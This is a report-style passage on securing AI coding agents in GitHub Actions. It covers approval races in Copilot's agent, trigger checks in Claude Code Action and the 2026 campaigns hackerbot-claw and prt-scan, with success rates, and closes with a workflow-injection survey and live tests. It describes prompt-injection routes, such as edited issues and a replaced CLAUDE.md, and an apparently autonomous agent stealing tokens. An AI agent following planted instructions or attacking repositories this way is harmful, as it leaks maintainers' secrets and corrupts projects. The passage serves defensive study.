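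The stricter test also stopped legitimate bots. It broke the AI code reviews at kernel-patches, a project that tests changes to the Linux kernel. The project's maintainers had "unknowingly relied on the bug", and they restored the reviews by listing the bots that could start them. The action also accepts a wildcard that allows every bot, but Anthropic now warns in *Security* that the action doesn't check whether allowed bots have write access or are installed. On a public repository, the wildcard therefore lets strangers' apps start the agent again. OpenAI's action for Codex avoids this by requiring owners to name each additional bot, according to OpenAI's *Security*.

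### Agents and comment commands open to anyone

A maintainer can also use the `allowed_non_write_users` setting to turn off the write-access test for people. Setting it to an asterisk, as Cline's triage workflow did, lets anyone start the agent. Anthropic labels the setting risky and says it is only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as one that can only write to issues. But Anthropic's example of a triage workflow used it, and RyotaK says many repositories got the problem from that example.

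RyotaK also disputes that permission to write to issues is very limited. It lets the holder edit other people's issues, including one in which a maintainer has just asked Claude for help. If an attacker stole a token with this permission and changed the issue before Claude fetched it, Claude would read the attacker's words as the maintainer's, in a run with much more access. In response, Anthropic made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. RyotaK still advises against the setting. By June 2026 he had reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

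The older counterpart is a comment command, a phrase that starts a workflow when someone posts it. Maintainers use these commands to run tests or deploy software, but if the workflow doesn't check who posted the command, strangers can use it too. The elementary-data workflow was even more exposed because any comment would start it.

Comment commands have become a common way to start agents. GitHub (2026) added them to Copilot's automations in August and lets the owner choose the phrase. OpenWrt, a project that makes router software, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* that accepts its command only from the repository's owner, members of the organisation and collaborators. This keeps strangers out, but it checks a person's relationship to the project rather than their current permissions, and a member of the organisation may have only read access to a particular repository.

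### The Copilot approval race

On 19 May 2025, GitHub released a preview of Copilot's coding agent, which works on a new branch. GitHub had anticipated some of the danger, announcing in April that workflows would no longer run automatically on Copilot's changes and that someone would have to approve the workflows, as with a pull request from a fork (GitHub, 2025).

Khan reported a way around this two days after the release. His *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes an attacker who submits a reasonable feature request and waits for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot. The attacker then adds instructions to the issue before Copilot reads it, and restores the original text afterwards. François Proulx of Boost Security independently found the same flaw. According to Boost Security's *Split-Second Side Doors*, the gap between the assignment and Copilot reading the issue was about three seconds.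 Reading the issue more carefully before assigning it would not have helped the maintainer, because the attacker had not yet added the instructions.

Those instructions could make Copilot add an unsafe workflow to its branch. GitHub required approval for runs that Copilot triggered, but not for runs of the new workflow that somebody else triggered. The attacker could therefore start the workflow with a pull request and steal the repository's secrets.

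GitHub repaired the second half of this chain first. On 22 May 2025 (23 May in Khan's timeline), it stopped pull requests aimed at Copilot's branches from triggering `pull_request_target` workflows. The race remained until July. Until then, an attacker could presumably still change what Copilot wrote, but could no longer use this route to run it with access to secrets. GitHub's December rule that takes such workflows from the default branch added further protection. Khan also reported a second route on 22 May. It still worked when he tested it on 2 December, and he withheld the details.

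Since August 2025, Copilot has acted on pull request comments only when someone with write access mentions it, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). GitHub also doesn't pass the agent comments from people without write access, and it prevents the person who asked Copilot for a pull request from approving that pull request.

GitHub loosened one check in March 2026 by letting administrators turn off the approval for Copilot's workflow runs. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), it explained that waiting for a person slowed down testing, but warned administrators that unreviewed code may gain write access or reach secrets if they skip approval. Khan had predicted that developers would tire of approving runs and automate the step, leaving the initial prompt as the only thing a person reviewed.

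### Older gates with the same gap

NVIDIA used a bot to test outsiders' code. After reading a pull request from a fork, a maintainer would comment "/ok to test", and the bot would copy the code to a branch in NVIDIA's own repository. The bot confirmed that a maintainer had written the comment, but it copied whatever the fork contained at the time of copying, which could include a commit the maintainer had never seen. GitHub then treated the branch as trusted because a bot with write access had created it. Anthropic's check had a similar flaw, since it also let a stranger's content through because of a bot's identity.

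Boost Security reported the flaw in April 2025, a month before Copilot's agent appeared. NVIDIA fixed it by requiring the maintainer to include the commit's hash in the comment, so that the bot can identify the version the maintainer approved.

GitHub's Branch Deploy action, which lets maintainers deploy a pull request by commenting on it, had a similar race condition. GitHub Security Lab reported it in January 2025, and a version with a deployment confirmation feature followed in March.

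The developers of Jupyter Notebook tried in 2024 to prevent such a race. Their workflow compared the time of a maintainer's comment with the time of the latest push. But the script looked for the push time in the wrong place, found nothing, and continued as if the check had passed. The researcher who had reported the original race reviewed the fix and missed the error, which Boost Security found in 2025. The script should have stopped the run when it couldn't find the push time.

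Each maintainer in these cases approved something they had read, but the software recorded only who approved it and when, then fetched the current version. Boost Security describes the error as a failure to bind "intent" to "state". The "safe to test" label has this flaw if the workflow fetches the latest code on the contributor's branch. Fetching the commit recorded when the maintainer attached the label fixes most of the problem, but the contributor could still have pushed a change while the maintainer was reading. A GitHub review is safer than a label or a comment because GitHub records the approval with the commit the maintainer was viewing.

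### Fixing the content an agent reads

Tying approval to a version is harder for an agent than for a CI pipeline, because a commit hash doesn't cover the issue, its comments or anything else the agent may fetch. Anthropic's action therefore leaves out comments written or edited after the trigger.

This works only if the action takes the cutoff time from the event that the maintainer authorised. *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* (Jha, August 2026) reports a case where it didn't. When a label started the agent, the action checked the permissions of the person in the original event but took the cutoff time from the issue's later history. Someone who could manage labels but not change code could move the cutoff forward and get a comment written after the maintainer's approval into the prompt.

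Jha's test comment supplied a value that the maintainer's task called for, and the run copied the value into a file, committed it and pushed it. The only instruction came from the maintainer, so training a model to ignore injected instructions would not help here. The test used a local stand-in for the model service, so it is good evidence about what the action put in the prompt and allowed the agent to do, but weaker evidence about how Claude would behave.

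Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker would need some standing in the project, a workflow triggered by a label, good timing and a task that used the added text. Anthropic had not confirmed a fixed version by 24 August.

### What the checks cost

Requiring write access to start an agent causes little inconvenience when the agent works for maintainers, who can start it with a comment. It is a much bigger obstacle for triage, because most new issues on a public project come from people without write access. A maintainer would have to start the agent for each of those issues, and would already have done part of the sorting by then. Owners can enforce the same limit through GitHub's actor rules, but that doesn't make public triage any easier.

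GitHub (2021) introduced required approval for first-time contributors to deter cryptocurrency miners. Each new commit needs its own approval. Owners could not opt out at first, but GitHub added settings ten weeks later in response to feedback. Owners can now require approval for every outside contributor, and under that setting an attacker is no longer exempt after having one change accepted.

Approval takes a maintainer's time on every update and makes contributors wait. In *Approving workflow runs from forks*, GitHub tells maintainers to inspect all the proposed changes, especially those to workflow files, and says it deletes runs that wait more than 30 days for approval. The requirement also doesn't cover many agents, because it doesn't apply to `pull_request_target` or to the issues and comments that start triage agents.

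Labels are quicker, since a maintainer can approve an issue with one click. But GitHub's triage role lets people attach labels without letting them change code, and projects give volunteers this role to help sort issues. If a label starts an agent with write access, the workflow should check who attached the label. Restricting the label to people with write access takes some work away from those volunteers.

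Boost Security recommends requiring another approval when a job requests important secrets. This would protect the secrets even if an earlier check failed, but someone has to be available to approve the request.

### When a maintainer asks an agent to read a stranger's issue

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported. The maintainer has write access, so the actor check passes. Nobody has edited the report, so an approval tied to its exact text would still be valid too. The agent then reads the stranger's text in a run that the maintainer authorised.

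Checking who started a fixed script can be enough if the script handles the issue's text safely. A maintainer who starts an agent may only want it to fix the bug, but the agent is also exposed to every other instruction in the issue.

The maintainer may not have seen those instructions. Khan distinguishes text that most people wouldn't check, such as the details of a long web address, from text that nobody could have checked because it appeared after the approval. GitHub fixed the race condition that allowed the second kind, but it does not consider prompt injection alone a vulnerability.

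The same problem can occur outside CI. In February 2026, The Hacker News reported on RoguePilot, a flaw that Orca Security had found in Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environment. An attacker could hide instructions in an issue and use them to take control of Copilot in a developer's own session. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. An actor check would not have stopped the attack, because the developer was entitled to use both Codespaces and Copilot.

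Anthropic's action removes several kinds of hidden text, but the company expects people to find new ways around the filter. It recommends reading an outsider's raw text before giving it to Claude. Owners can also restrict whose comments Claude receives, a defence that Isbarov and colleagues tested (see "Live tests of attacks and defences: GitInject"). Neither the filter nor this restriction removes visible text that the agent needs for its task, such as the bug report.

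A maintainer could instead review what the agent proposes to do. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) added a way for agents to suggest changes to issues and wait for approval, but described it as "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to change issues can skip the suggestion and make the change directly. A staged write prevents this because the agent never holds that permission.

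## Automated attack campaigns of 2026

Researchers found most of the agent flaws described so far, usually by testing them on their own copies of a repository. Three automated campaigns in 2026, two of which probably used AI, provide evidence of what attackers try on other people's repositories. Nearly all the attempts targeted ordinary scripts through flaws that GitHub Security Lab had described in 2021.

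### hackerbot-claw

On 20 February 2026, somebody created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. According to *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), a report by the security company StepSecurity, the account also published its method, which was to scan public repositories for 47 vulnerability patterns, check what it found, and attack. SC Media reports a claimed total of 47,391 repositories scanned.

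The account attacked very few of them. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, describe the campaign from the side of Datadog, one of the targets. They retrieved the account's activity log from GitHub, which listed 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* names eight repositories:

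| Repository | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of software in the Go language | Code in a fork pull request | Attacker stole a token with write access |
| Trivy | Code in a fork pull request | Attacker took over the repository |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | Fork's script, started by a comment command | Attacker's code ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | File names, with a comment command | Attacker's code ran and pushed a harmless commit |
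| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Branch name, with a comment command | Attacker's code probably ran |
| RustPython, a Python interpreter | Branch name | Shell started the command, which then failed |
| ambient-code's platform | Configuration-file injection | Agent refused twice |
| Datadog's datadog-agent | Prompt injection in issues | Agent refused twice |

Sharma's report gives three totals for the successful attacks (at least four, at least six, and five out of seven), probably because StepSecurity kept updating it during the campaign. The attacker's code certainly ran in four repositories. In Microsoft's repository, the evidence is that a step took more than two and a half minutes instead of milliseconds. In RustPython's repository, an encoding error stopped the attacker's code after the shell had begun to execute it.

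Three of the six script targets had a comment command that a stranger could use. Because comments started those three, neither the checkout restriction that GitHub added in June nor the default block would have protected them.

### Detection and damage at Datadog

Datadog uses a language model to screen incoming pull requests for malicious changes. The system raised an alert 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw opened its first pull request, but the attacker's command had run 16 seconds before the alert. That command failed. The attacker opened a second pull request 18 minutes later, and its command worked. Within about two minutes, the attacker had pushed a new branch to the repository. Datadog merged a fix 11 hours after the first attempt.

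The workflow's job token could write to code and pull requests. The damage was small because Datadog's organisation-wide rules require a pull request for any change to a default branch, restrict changes to version tags, and stop workflows from approving pull requests. The run also had no critical secrets. These limits worked even though nobody had noticed the faulty workflow. Datadog Security Labs later wrote that the company's controls had "stopped the attack from being successful", but Hamsen and colleagues more accurately describe it as a successful exploit with limited impact.

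The token stolen from awesome-go had the same two permissions. The attacker needed six attempts over 18 hours to get it, and the first four failed for technical reasons. Sharma says the token would have let the attacker change code and merge pull requests, but reports no sign that the attacker did either.

### Trivy

Trivy suffered by far the worst damage. The attacker used a stolen personal access token to make the repository private, put an empty one in its place, delete years of releases, and publish a suspicious version of Trivy's code editor extension. The blogger Robert says the extension used prompt injection against AI agents on developers' own machines, and he puts the exposure at about 34 hours.

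It is unclear whether hackerbot-claw stole the token. Sharma attributes the theft to a pull request that hackerbot-claw opened on 28 February, 19 minutes before somebody used the token. But Boost Security found that another account, MegaGame10418, had attacked the same workflow early on 27 February, about five hours before the automated campaign began, and thinks the attacker most likely got the token then. If so, the most serious result credited to the bot may have come from an earlier, manual attack. A Trivy maintainer who examined the audit logs believes the same person probably controlled both accounts.

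A month before, MegaGame10418 had tried a branch-name injection on a New Relic test repository. The account suspected in the Cline attack had also done this, but that is weak evidence of a connection, since Boost Security saw three accounts attack the repository on the same day.

Boost Security's scanner flagged Trivy's workflow on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack. The company doesn't say whether it warned the maintainers, but it says its free, open-source scanner would also have found the flaw.

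Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, began replacing credentials on 1 March but missed some, much as Ultralytics and Cline had. On 19 March an attacker used the remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code. The attacker also published the malicious release that later affected LiteLLM. In its timeline, Aqua attributes both attacks to one actor. But Datadog Security Labs attributes the March releases to a group called TeamPCP and lists hackerbot-claw as a separate case, so the later attacker may have been someone else.

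### Two agents that refused

ambient-code's platform repository used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review pull requests. Its workflow ran under `pull_request_target`, fetched the fork's code, let anyone start the agent, and had a token with write access. Anthropic's documentation does not recommend any of these choices. In a pull request, the attacker replaced CLAUDE.md, which Claude loads as the project's instructions, with instructions to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval.

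Sharma confirms from the run's records that Claude loaded the file, identified it as an attack, and posted a warning to the maintainers. The attacker then tried a version that looked more like an ordinary review policy, and Claude refused that too. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

Sharma concludes that "the only defense that held was Claude's prompt injection detection", which gives the model too much credit. The workflow let Claude run only a few commands, for reading pull requests, listing issues and posting comments, so a misled agent should not have been able to commit anything, though it could still have posted the false approval. Because Claude refused, the attack did not test the limits on its tools.

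The other two refusals came from Datadog's main repository, where Claude assigns new issues to teams. About two hours after its first attack on the company, hackerbot-claw opened an issue with instructions for Claude to label every open issue, and a second with instructions to edit the file that lists who must review changes. The attacker had evidently read the workflow's prompt, because the first issue referred to the prompt's defensive instructions. Hamsen and colleagues report that Claude recognised both attempts and that a successful injection would not have reached any sensitive secrets.

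The four recorded refusals come from only two repositories, one attacker and one company's models. Even if the attempts had been independent, an attack that works one time in three would fail four times in a row about 20% of the time. In these attempts, the attacker never asked Claude to reveal a credential, which was the aim of the attacks in Comment and Control.

Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. hackerbot-claw made only two attempts on each agent.

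### prt-scan

In the prt-scan campaign, one attacker made many attempts to steal credentials through pull requests. The attacker searched for repositories that used `pull_request_target`, forked them, added credential-stealing code to a file that the pipeline was likely to run, and opened a pull request with a bland title about build configuration. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen was the first to identify the campaign publicly, on 2 April 2026. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces it back to 11 March, three weeks earlier.

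Wiz counted well over 500 pull requests from six accounts. One account opened more than 475 of them in 26 hours, starting two minutes after the attacker created the account. SafeDep's *prt-scan* counted at least 256 pull requests from the same account on 3 April. The targets ranged from hobby projects to repositories owned by Amazon Web Services and Palo Alto Networks.

Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded. Most of the successful attempts affected small projects and exposed only a job token that soon expired, but Wiz also verified thefts of longer-lived credentials for Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Netlify. The attacker also compromised 106 versions of two npm packages with the same maintainer.

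Much of the malicious code could not have worked because several stages needed write permissions that the stolen tokens usually lacked, and the attacker sometimes added a build file for the wrong programming language. SafeDep found that the code sent secrets out through workflow logs and pull request comments, without using an outside server. Restricting which servers the runner could contact would not have stopped this, but it could have stopped hackerbot-claw, whose attacks on scripts relied on its own servers.

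Sentry, OpenSearch, NixOS and other well-known projects blocked the attack. Wiz credits approval requirements for first-time contributors, restrictions on who could start a workflow, and workflows that ran only when certain files changed. Since GitHub's built-in approval doesn't cover `pull_request_target`, the projects that relied on approval presumably either used the ordinary trigger for the targeted workflows or built their own approval step.

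### The September campaign

On 1 September 2026, an attacker posted malicious issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories. According to Owen, who summarises a report in The Register, researchers at the security company Radware counted 83 posts, 77 of them within 43 minutes and the other six within the next two minutes. Each contained a shell command in a part of the text that GitHub doesn't display. The command was supposed to collect the run's environment variables, which often include secrets, and send them to the attacker.

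The targets included projects from Google and Microsoft, the Brave browser, GitHub's documentation and, again, Trivy. The posts came from 74 accounts, many with a history of real development work. Radware therefore thinks the attacker had probably taken those accounts over, and it suspects a single person was responsible. An established account may get past a filter that screens out new users, but it wouldn't pass a check for write access to the target repository.

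Radware found evidence in the logs of two runs that the command had executed. It could not determine whether the attacker had obtained write access or changed any code. The Register published the findings on 29 October, eight weeks after the attack. Radware told all the maintainers, and most of the repositories were no longer vulnerable by then. The researchers found the posts while studying prompt injection on GitHub, but the posts were written to run commands in the shell.

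### Success rates

The three campaigns allow rough estimates of how often an attack works:

| Campaign | Attempts counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| hackerbot-claw | 8 named repositories | 4 certain, up to 6 possible | 50–75% |
| prt-scan | More than 450 pull requests | "Dozens", according to Wiz | About 5–10% |
| September campaign | 61 repositories | 2 with evidence of execution | At least 3% |

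An attack counts as a success here if the attacker's code ran, even if it caused little or no harm. The prt-scan range is an estimate because Wiz gives only an upper limit and the word "dozens", which implies at least 24 successes. The September rate assumes the two runs belonged to different repositories. It is a minimum because Radware may not have been able to see the logs of every run.

These figures mostly reflect how carefully each attacker chose targets. hackerbot-claw looked for a specific flaw before it attacked. If it really scanned 47,391 repositories, its six possible successes are about one in every 7,900 repositories scanned. The prt-scan attacker chose repositories by their trigger but often misjudged what would run there. The September attacker may not have checked the workflow files.

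The prt-scan attacker could make hundreds of attempts with little effort, so even a success rate below 10% yielded cloud credentials and control of two packages. Defenders have more work, because each maintainer has to find out whether an attempt worked and which credentials to replace.

### How much the attackers used AI

The evidence that hackerbot-claw was autonomous comes largely from its own profile. Boost Security says hackerbot-claw used OpenClaw, the same open-source agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. Its repeated attempts on awesome-go fit an agent that learns from error messages, but a person could have made them too. In *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, Upwind calls the campaign fully autonomous and guesses that a penetration tester was behind it, but a well-meaning tester is unlikely to have deleted Trivy's releases.

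The best evidence that the prt-scan attacker used AI is that the April waves included test files and build scripts written to suit each project's language, whereas the early waves relied on crude shell scripts. Wiz also cites the campaign's speed, about seven pull requests an hour, but an ordinary script could work that fast. That rate also doesn't match Wiz's count of 475 in 26 hours, which is about 18 an hour. For the September campaign, Owen doesn't mention the attacker using AI, and posting 83 texts in 45 minutes requires only a script.

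AI probably helped most with adapting an attack to each repository. It wasn't needed to find the flaws, since Boost Security's conventional scanner had already found the one in Trivy. The attackers also had reason to target scripts rather than agents, because a workflow that pastes a branch name into a shell command will do so every time, while a model may refuse a malicious instruction.

Public warnings came quickly once people noticed hackerbot-claw. Robinson (2026) published the advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* on 1 March, while the campaign was still running. RustPython was attacked the next day.

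Attackers with stolen credentials reached far more repositories than any of these campaigns did. StepSecurity reports that in May 2026 a campaign called Megalodon exploited weak branch protection to add malicious workflows to more than 5,500 repositories within six hours. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that in November attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the malicious code ran in more than 1,800 of them, or about 3%, and that it spread through stolen tokens. A single trigger flaw can supply such tokens, as Trivy's did in late February.

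## A survey of 13,392 AI-assisted workflows

The attackers of 2026 tried too few agents to show how many are open to strangers. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues used a program they had written, TaintAWI, to analyse the files of 13,392 workflows that use a published AI action, from 10,792 repositories. They judged 496 of them (3.7%) exploitable. In most of these, a script acted on a model's answer without checking it well enough.

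### Prompt-to-Agent and Prompt-to-Script

Wang and colleagues call the flaw "agentic workflow injection" and divide it into two patterns. In the Prompt-to-Agent pattern, a stranger's text enters the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent may use them to follow instructions in the text. Google's triage agent leaked its keys this way. In the Prompt-to-Script pattern, a stranger's text influences a model's answer, and a later script acts on that answer. The model needs no tools for this, because the script can hold a write token.

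The issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository contains both patterns. An agent chooses labels in one job, and a script attaches them in a second. The workflow turns off the write-access check that OpenAI enables by default, so anyone can start it by opening an issue.

### How TaintAWI follows a stranger's text

TaintAWI uses taint analysis, as does ARGUS, the tool that Muralee and colleagues built for ordinary workflows. Taint analysis marks outsiders' data as tainted and traces where it could go, without running anything. TaintAWI adds rules for language models.

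For those rules, TaintAWI has to know which of an action's inputs are prompts and which of its outputs a model writes. Wang and colleagues had a language model extract this from the files and documentation of 1,033 actions. They checked a random 100 of its records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. The analysis then has five steps, shown here on the Codex labeller:

1. TaintAWI marks every field that a stranger can write, here the issue's title and body.
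2. It follows the marked text through variables, files, steps and jobs. In the labeller, the text goes straight into the prompt.
3. If marked text enters a prompt, TaintAWI also marks whatever the model returns. The list of labels is now tainted, and TaintAWI follows it into the second job.
4. It discards any path that a stranger can't start because an effective check stands in the way. The labeller lets everyone in, so its paths remain.
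5. It reports the remaining paths that end in an agent's prompt or in a command that can change something. The labeller has one of each.

A model's answer may not repeat any words from the issue, and TaintAWI cannot tell whether a particular model would be misled, so the third step assumes that it would be. The fourth step ignores any instruction in the prompt to resist injection, because the model reads that instruction together with the text it is supposed to resist.

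Checking the whole sample took about 12 minutes on one server, so a project could run this kind of check every time somebody edits a workflow.

### From 881 paths to 496 cases

TaintAWI found 881 workflows with a path from a stranger's text to a sensitive operation. An effective check protected 362 of them, which left 519 alerts. Wang and colleagues reviewed every alert by hand and confirmed 496. Of these, 343 were previously unreported, and the other 153 were already reported but still unfixed.

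Most of the protected workflows were protected by the action they used. A check built into the action protected 335 of the 881 workflows, while only 56 (6.4%) had an effective check in the workflow itself (29 had both). Only 21 of the 1,033 actions include such a check, but this makes the gap look slightly worse than it is, because 301 of the actions don't use a language model at all. Two of the 21, Claude Code Action and the Codex action, together account for about 43% of the workflows in the sample.

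In 86.5% of the confirmed cases, the stranger's text came from an issue. It came from a pull request title or description in 10.1% and from a comment in 4.8%, with some cases involving more than one source. GitHub's default block on `pull_request_target` would therefore not affect most of these workflows.

The share of exploitable workflows varies widely between actions:

| Action | Built-in caller check | Workflows in the sample | Confirmed cases | Share |
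|---|---|---|---|---|
| actions/ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The two actions with a built-in check have the lowest rates, although researchers have found ways past such checks (see "Checks on who may start an agent"). The check probably isn't the only reason, because people also use the actions for different jobs. For example, a workflow in which Claude answers a maintainer's comment may never put a stranger's issue in the prompt. Without actions/ai-inference, the overall share falls from 3.7% to about 0.8%.

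The 3.7% is higher than the rate of about one in 260 estimated for ordinary workflows from Muralee and colleagues' results, but that estimate counted only flaws serious enough to compromise a repository. The newer sample is also far from complete. It contains 5,212 workflows that use Claude Code Action, while GitInject counted roughly 30,300 in September. Some of the difference must come from growth, and some probably from the limits of GitHub's code search.

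### Why one action accounts for most of the cases

Wang and colleagues don't class GitHub's actions/ai-inference as an agent, because it only returns text, so all 393 of its cases belong to the Prompt-to-Script pattern by definition. Only 26 other cases fit that pattern. The finding that a model's answer reached a script in 84.5% of cases therefore mostly reflects how people used this one action.

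Many of them had copied a template from GitHub's official collection that asked a model to summarise each new issue and then posted the summary as a comment. The template used a placeholder to insert the summary into a shell command, so the shell could execute part of what the model had written. This is ordinary script injection, except that the attacker's text goes through a model first. The usual fix works, and GitHub applied it in late February 2026 by changing the template to pass the summary through an environment variable. The old version had already stored the summary in one but hadn't used it. GitHub couldn't change the copies, though, and 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI flagged still contained the old version.

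These numbers are already out of date. The action called its models through GitHub Models, which GitHub shut down on 30 July (GitHub, 2026). Willison (2026) writes in *9th August 2026* that he learned of the shutdown when one of his own workflows failed. It has presumably disabled many of the 393 workflows, which would also have removed their flaws.

Owners who moved to another provider may have kept the flaw, since a new model doesn't change the script that uses its answer. They may also have added a secret to the workflow. Willison's workflow used to call the model with the GitHub credential that every run already has, but now uses an OpenAI key. He set a monthly spending limit on the key, which would also cap the bill if somebody stole it.

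### What the older scanners missed

Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same workflows. Prompt Injection Scanner looks for keywords that suggest a workflow uses a model, and Aikido's rules match risky patterns in the text of a workflow file. ARGUS and GitHub's CodeQL do taint analysis.

| Scanner | Alerts | Prompt-to-Agent cases found, of 103 | Prompt-to-Script cases found, of 419 |
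|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 0 |
| Aikido's rules | 1,658 | 73 | 0 |
| ARGUS | 831 | 66 | 0 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 0 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 103 | 419 |

TaintAWI's perfect score was guaranteed, because the list of cases consists of its own confirmed alerts. The zeros for ARGUS and CodeQL also follow from how Wang and colleagues set up the comparison. They specified for both programs which inputs were prompts, but not which outputs came from a model, because that would have meant rebuilding TaintAWI's main feature in them. With that feature switched off, TaintAWI itself found only 103 of the 496 cases. The older scanners found between 64% and 76% of the Prompt-to-Agent cases, but raised so many false alarms that the real cases were hard to pick out.

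Wang and colleagues looked for cases TaintAWI had missed by reviewing 400 alerts that only the older scanners had raised, and found that 13 were real. At that rate, TaintAWI would have missed up to about 190 cases across all such alerts, though the true number is probably lower because the scanners must often have flagged the same workflow. TaintAWI would probably also miss workflows that pass an agent only an issue's number, a setup that Wang and colleagues recommend as safer despite its weaknesses (see "Secrets leaked by review and triage agents").

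Scanners have since improved, but not much on this point. In July, GitHub (2026) added a prompt injection check to CodeQL, but it covers JavaScript and TypeScript applications, not workflow files. In August, GitHub (2026) updated CodeQL's workflow checks to account for read-only caches and listed no change concerning prompts or model output. Trail of Bits' *Agentic Actions Auditor* covers workflows that run agents. It explains how to trace outsiders' text into a prompt, including through environment variables, and how to review the agent's tools and the list of people who may start it.

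### What "exploitable" means

Wang and colleagues confirmed each case by reading the workflow and judging that a stranger's text could reach the sensitive operation. They didn't run the workflows against a model, so their reported precision of 95.6% measures how often a human reviewer agreed with TaintAWI about a file. It doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

*We cannot simulate AI security research*, an essay by the team behind GitInject, argues that most of these attacks would fail in practice. An attacker must start the workflow, get text to the model, and mislead it, and the run must have access worth using. The essay says outsiders can rarely start such workflows. That objection is weak here because TaintAWI had already discarded 362 workflows with effective checks.

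The objection about misleading the model is stronger, but it depends on the model. Leading models have become hard to mislead, but an example in GitHub's tutorial for actions/ai-inference uses Ministral 3B, a very small model that is probably much easier to mislead. The essay doesn't test any of the 496 cases either, so its "most" is a guess. Success rates from live runs exist for only a few products (see "Live tests of attacks and defences: GitInject").

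Of the 343 new cases, Wang and colleagues gave priority to 187 in repositories that had at least one star, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or a record of a successful run. The other 156 presumably had neither, so some of those workflows may never have worked. Of the 187 priority cases, 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a flaw, so the researchers first had to ask for one. They formally reported the remaining 85 and received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases. Two received CVE numbers, one in nnU-Net, a tool for analysing medical images, and one in XTuner, a toolkit for training language models. A maintainer's acceptance of a report is good evidence that the design is unsafe, but it doesn't show that anyone could have misled the model.

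The possible effects also vary widely. In 78.8% of the cases, the workflow could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment. Shell or tool execution appeared in 61.9%, and changes to files in 16.3%. These categories overlap, and Wang and colleagues don't say in how many of the shell cases a stranger could choose the command. A workflow counts as one case whether a stranger can get a bug filed as a feature request or get commands executed through the summary template. The 3.7% is best read as the share of workflows that let a stranger's words influence something without an adequate check. The share in which a stranger could do serious damage must be smaller, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

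### Checking a model's answer before a script uses it

Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model's answer against a strict format or a list of permitted values before a script acts on it. The Codex labeller does part of this. The complete workflow file, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, requires Codex to return only a list of text strings, and the script stops if it doesn't receive a list. The script also passes each label to GitHub's command-line tool as a separate quoted argument, so the shell won't run a label as a command.

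The prompt names 24 labels that Codex may choose from, but neither the required format nor the script enforces that list. A misled model could therefore attach any label that exists in the repository. An allowed list in the script would fix this with a few lines of code:

| Codex returns | With the format check OpenAI uses | With an allowed list added |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph of text | Rejected | Rejected |
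| A label that exists but isn't among the 24 | Attached | Rejected |
| A wrong label from among the 24 | Attached | Attached |

The method can't catch the case in the last row. A stranger might still get a crash report labelled "enhancement", or "safety-check" added to a trivial request. The script can't recognise the mistake because it would have to understand the issue, which is the model's job. A maintainer who notices can correct the label, so the harm is usually small. It would be larger if another workflow treated one of the permitted labels as an approval, so such labels don't belong on the list.

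The check has to cover every part of the model's output. An official example workflow for Google's Gemini action triaged issues in scheduled batches. The model returned each issue's number with a set of labels for it. The workflow checked the labels but not the numbers, so a stranger's issue could cause the script to relabel an unrelated issue or pull request. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or something close to it. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw.

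The Codex labeller doesn't have this problem because its script takes the issue number from GitHub's event record. A workflow that handles a batch could check that each issue number the model returns is one it sent, but one issue in the batch could still influence the labels on the others. Giving the model one issue at a time would prevent that but would require more calls.

A list of allowed values doesn't work for free text such as summaries. The corrected summary template keeps the model's text out of the shell but still posts it on the project's page, so a stranger may be able to influence text that appears to come from the project.

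Checking the answer also comes too late for the Prompt-to-Agent pattern, because an agent can misuse its tools before it returns anything. OpenAI limits that risk separately by giving the job that runs Codex a token that can only read the code, and letting only the second job write to issues. The first job still needs an OpenAI API key, which checking the labels doesn't protect.

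## Live tests of attacks and defences: GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues used GitInject to test whether agents in live workflows follow a stranger's instructions, and whether the runner then allows any harm. Most of the recent models they tested ignored instructions planted in a pull request's description, but most followed the same instructions when they arrived in a file that the agent treats as coming from the repository's owner.

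### How GitInject runs an attack

For each run, GitInject creates a public GitHub repository and adds source code, a workflow and the secrets it needs. It opens a pull request or an issue containing the attack, waits for GitHub to run the workflow, records the outcome and deletes the repository. The agent therefore works on a real runner with a real job token, and GitHub's permissions and the agent's sandbox affect the result as they would in an ordinary project. The researchers owned all the repositories and paid the bills themselves.

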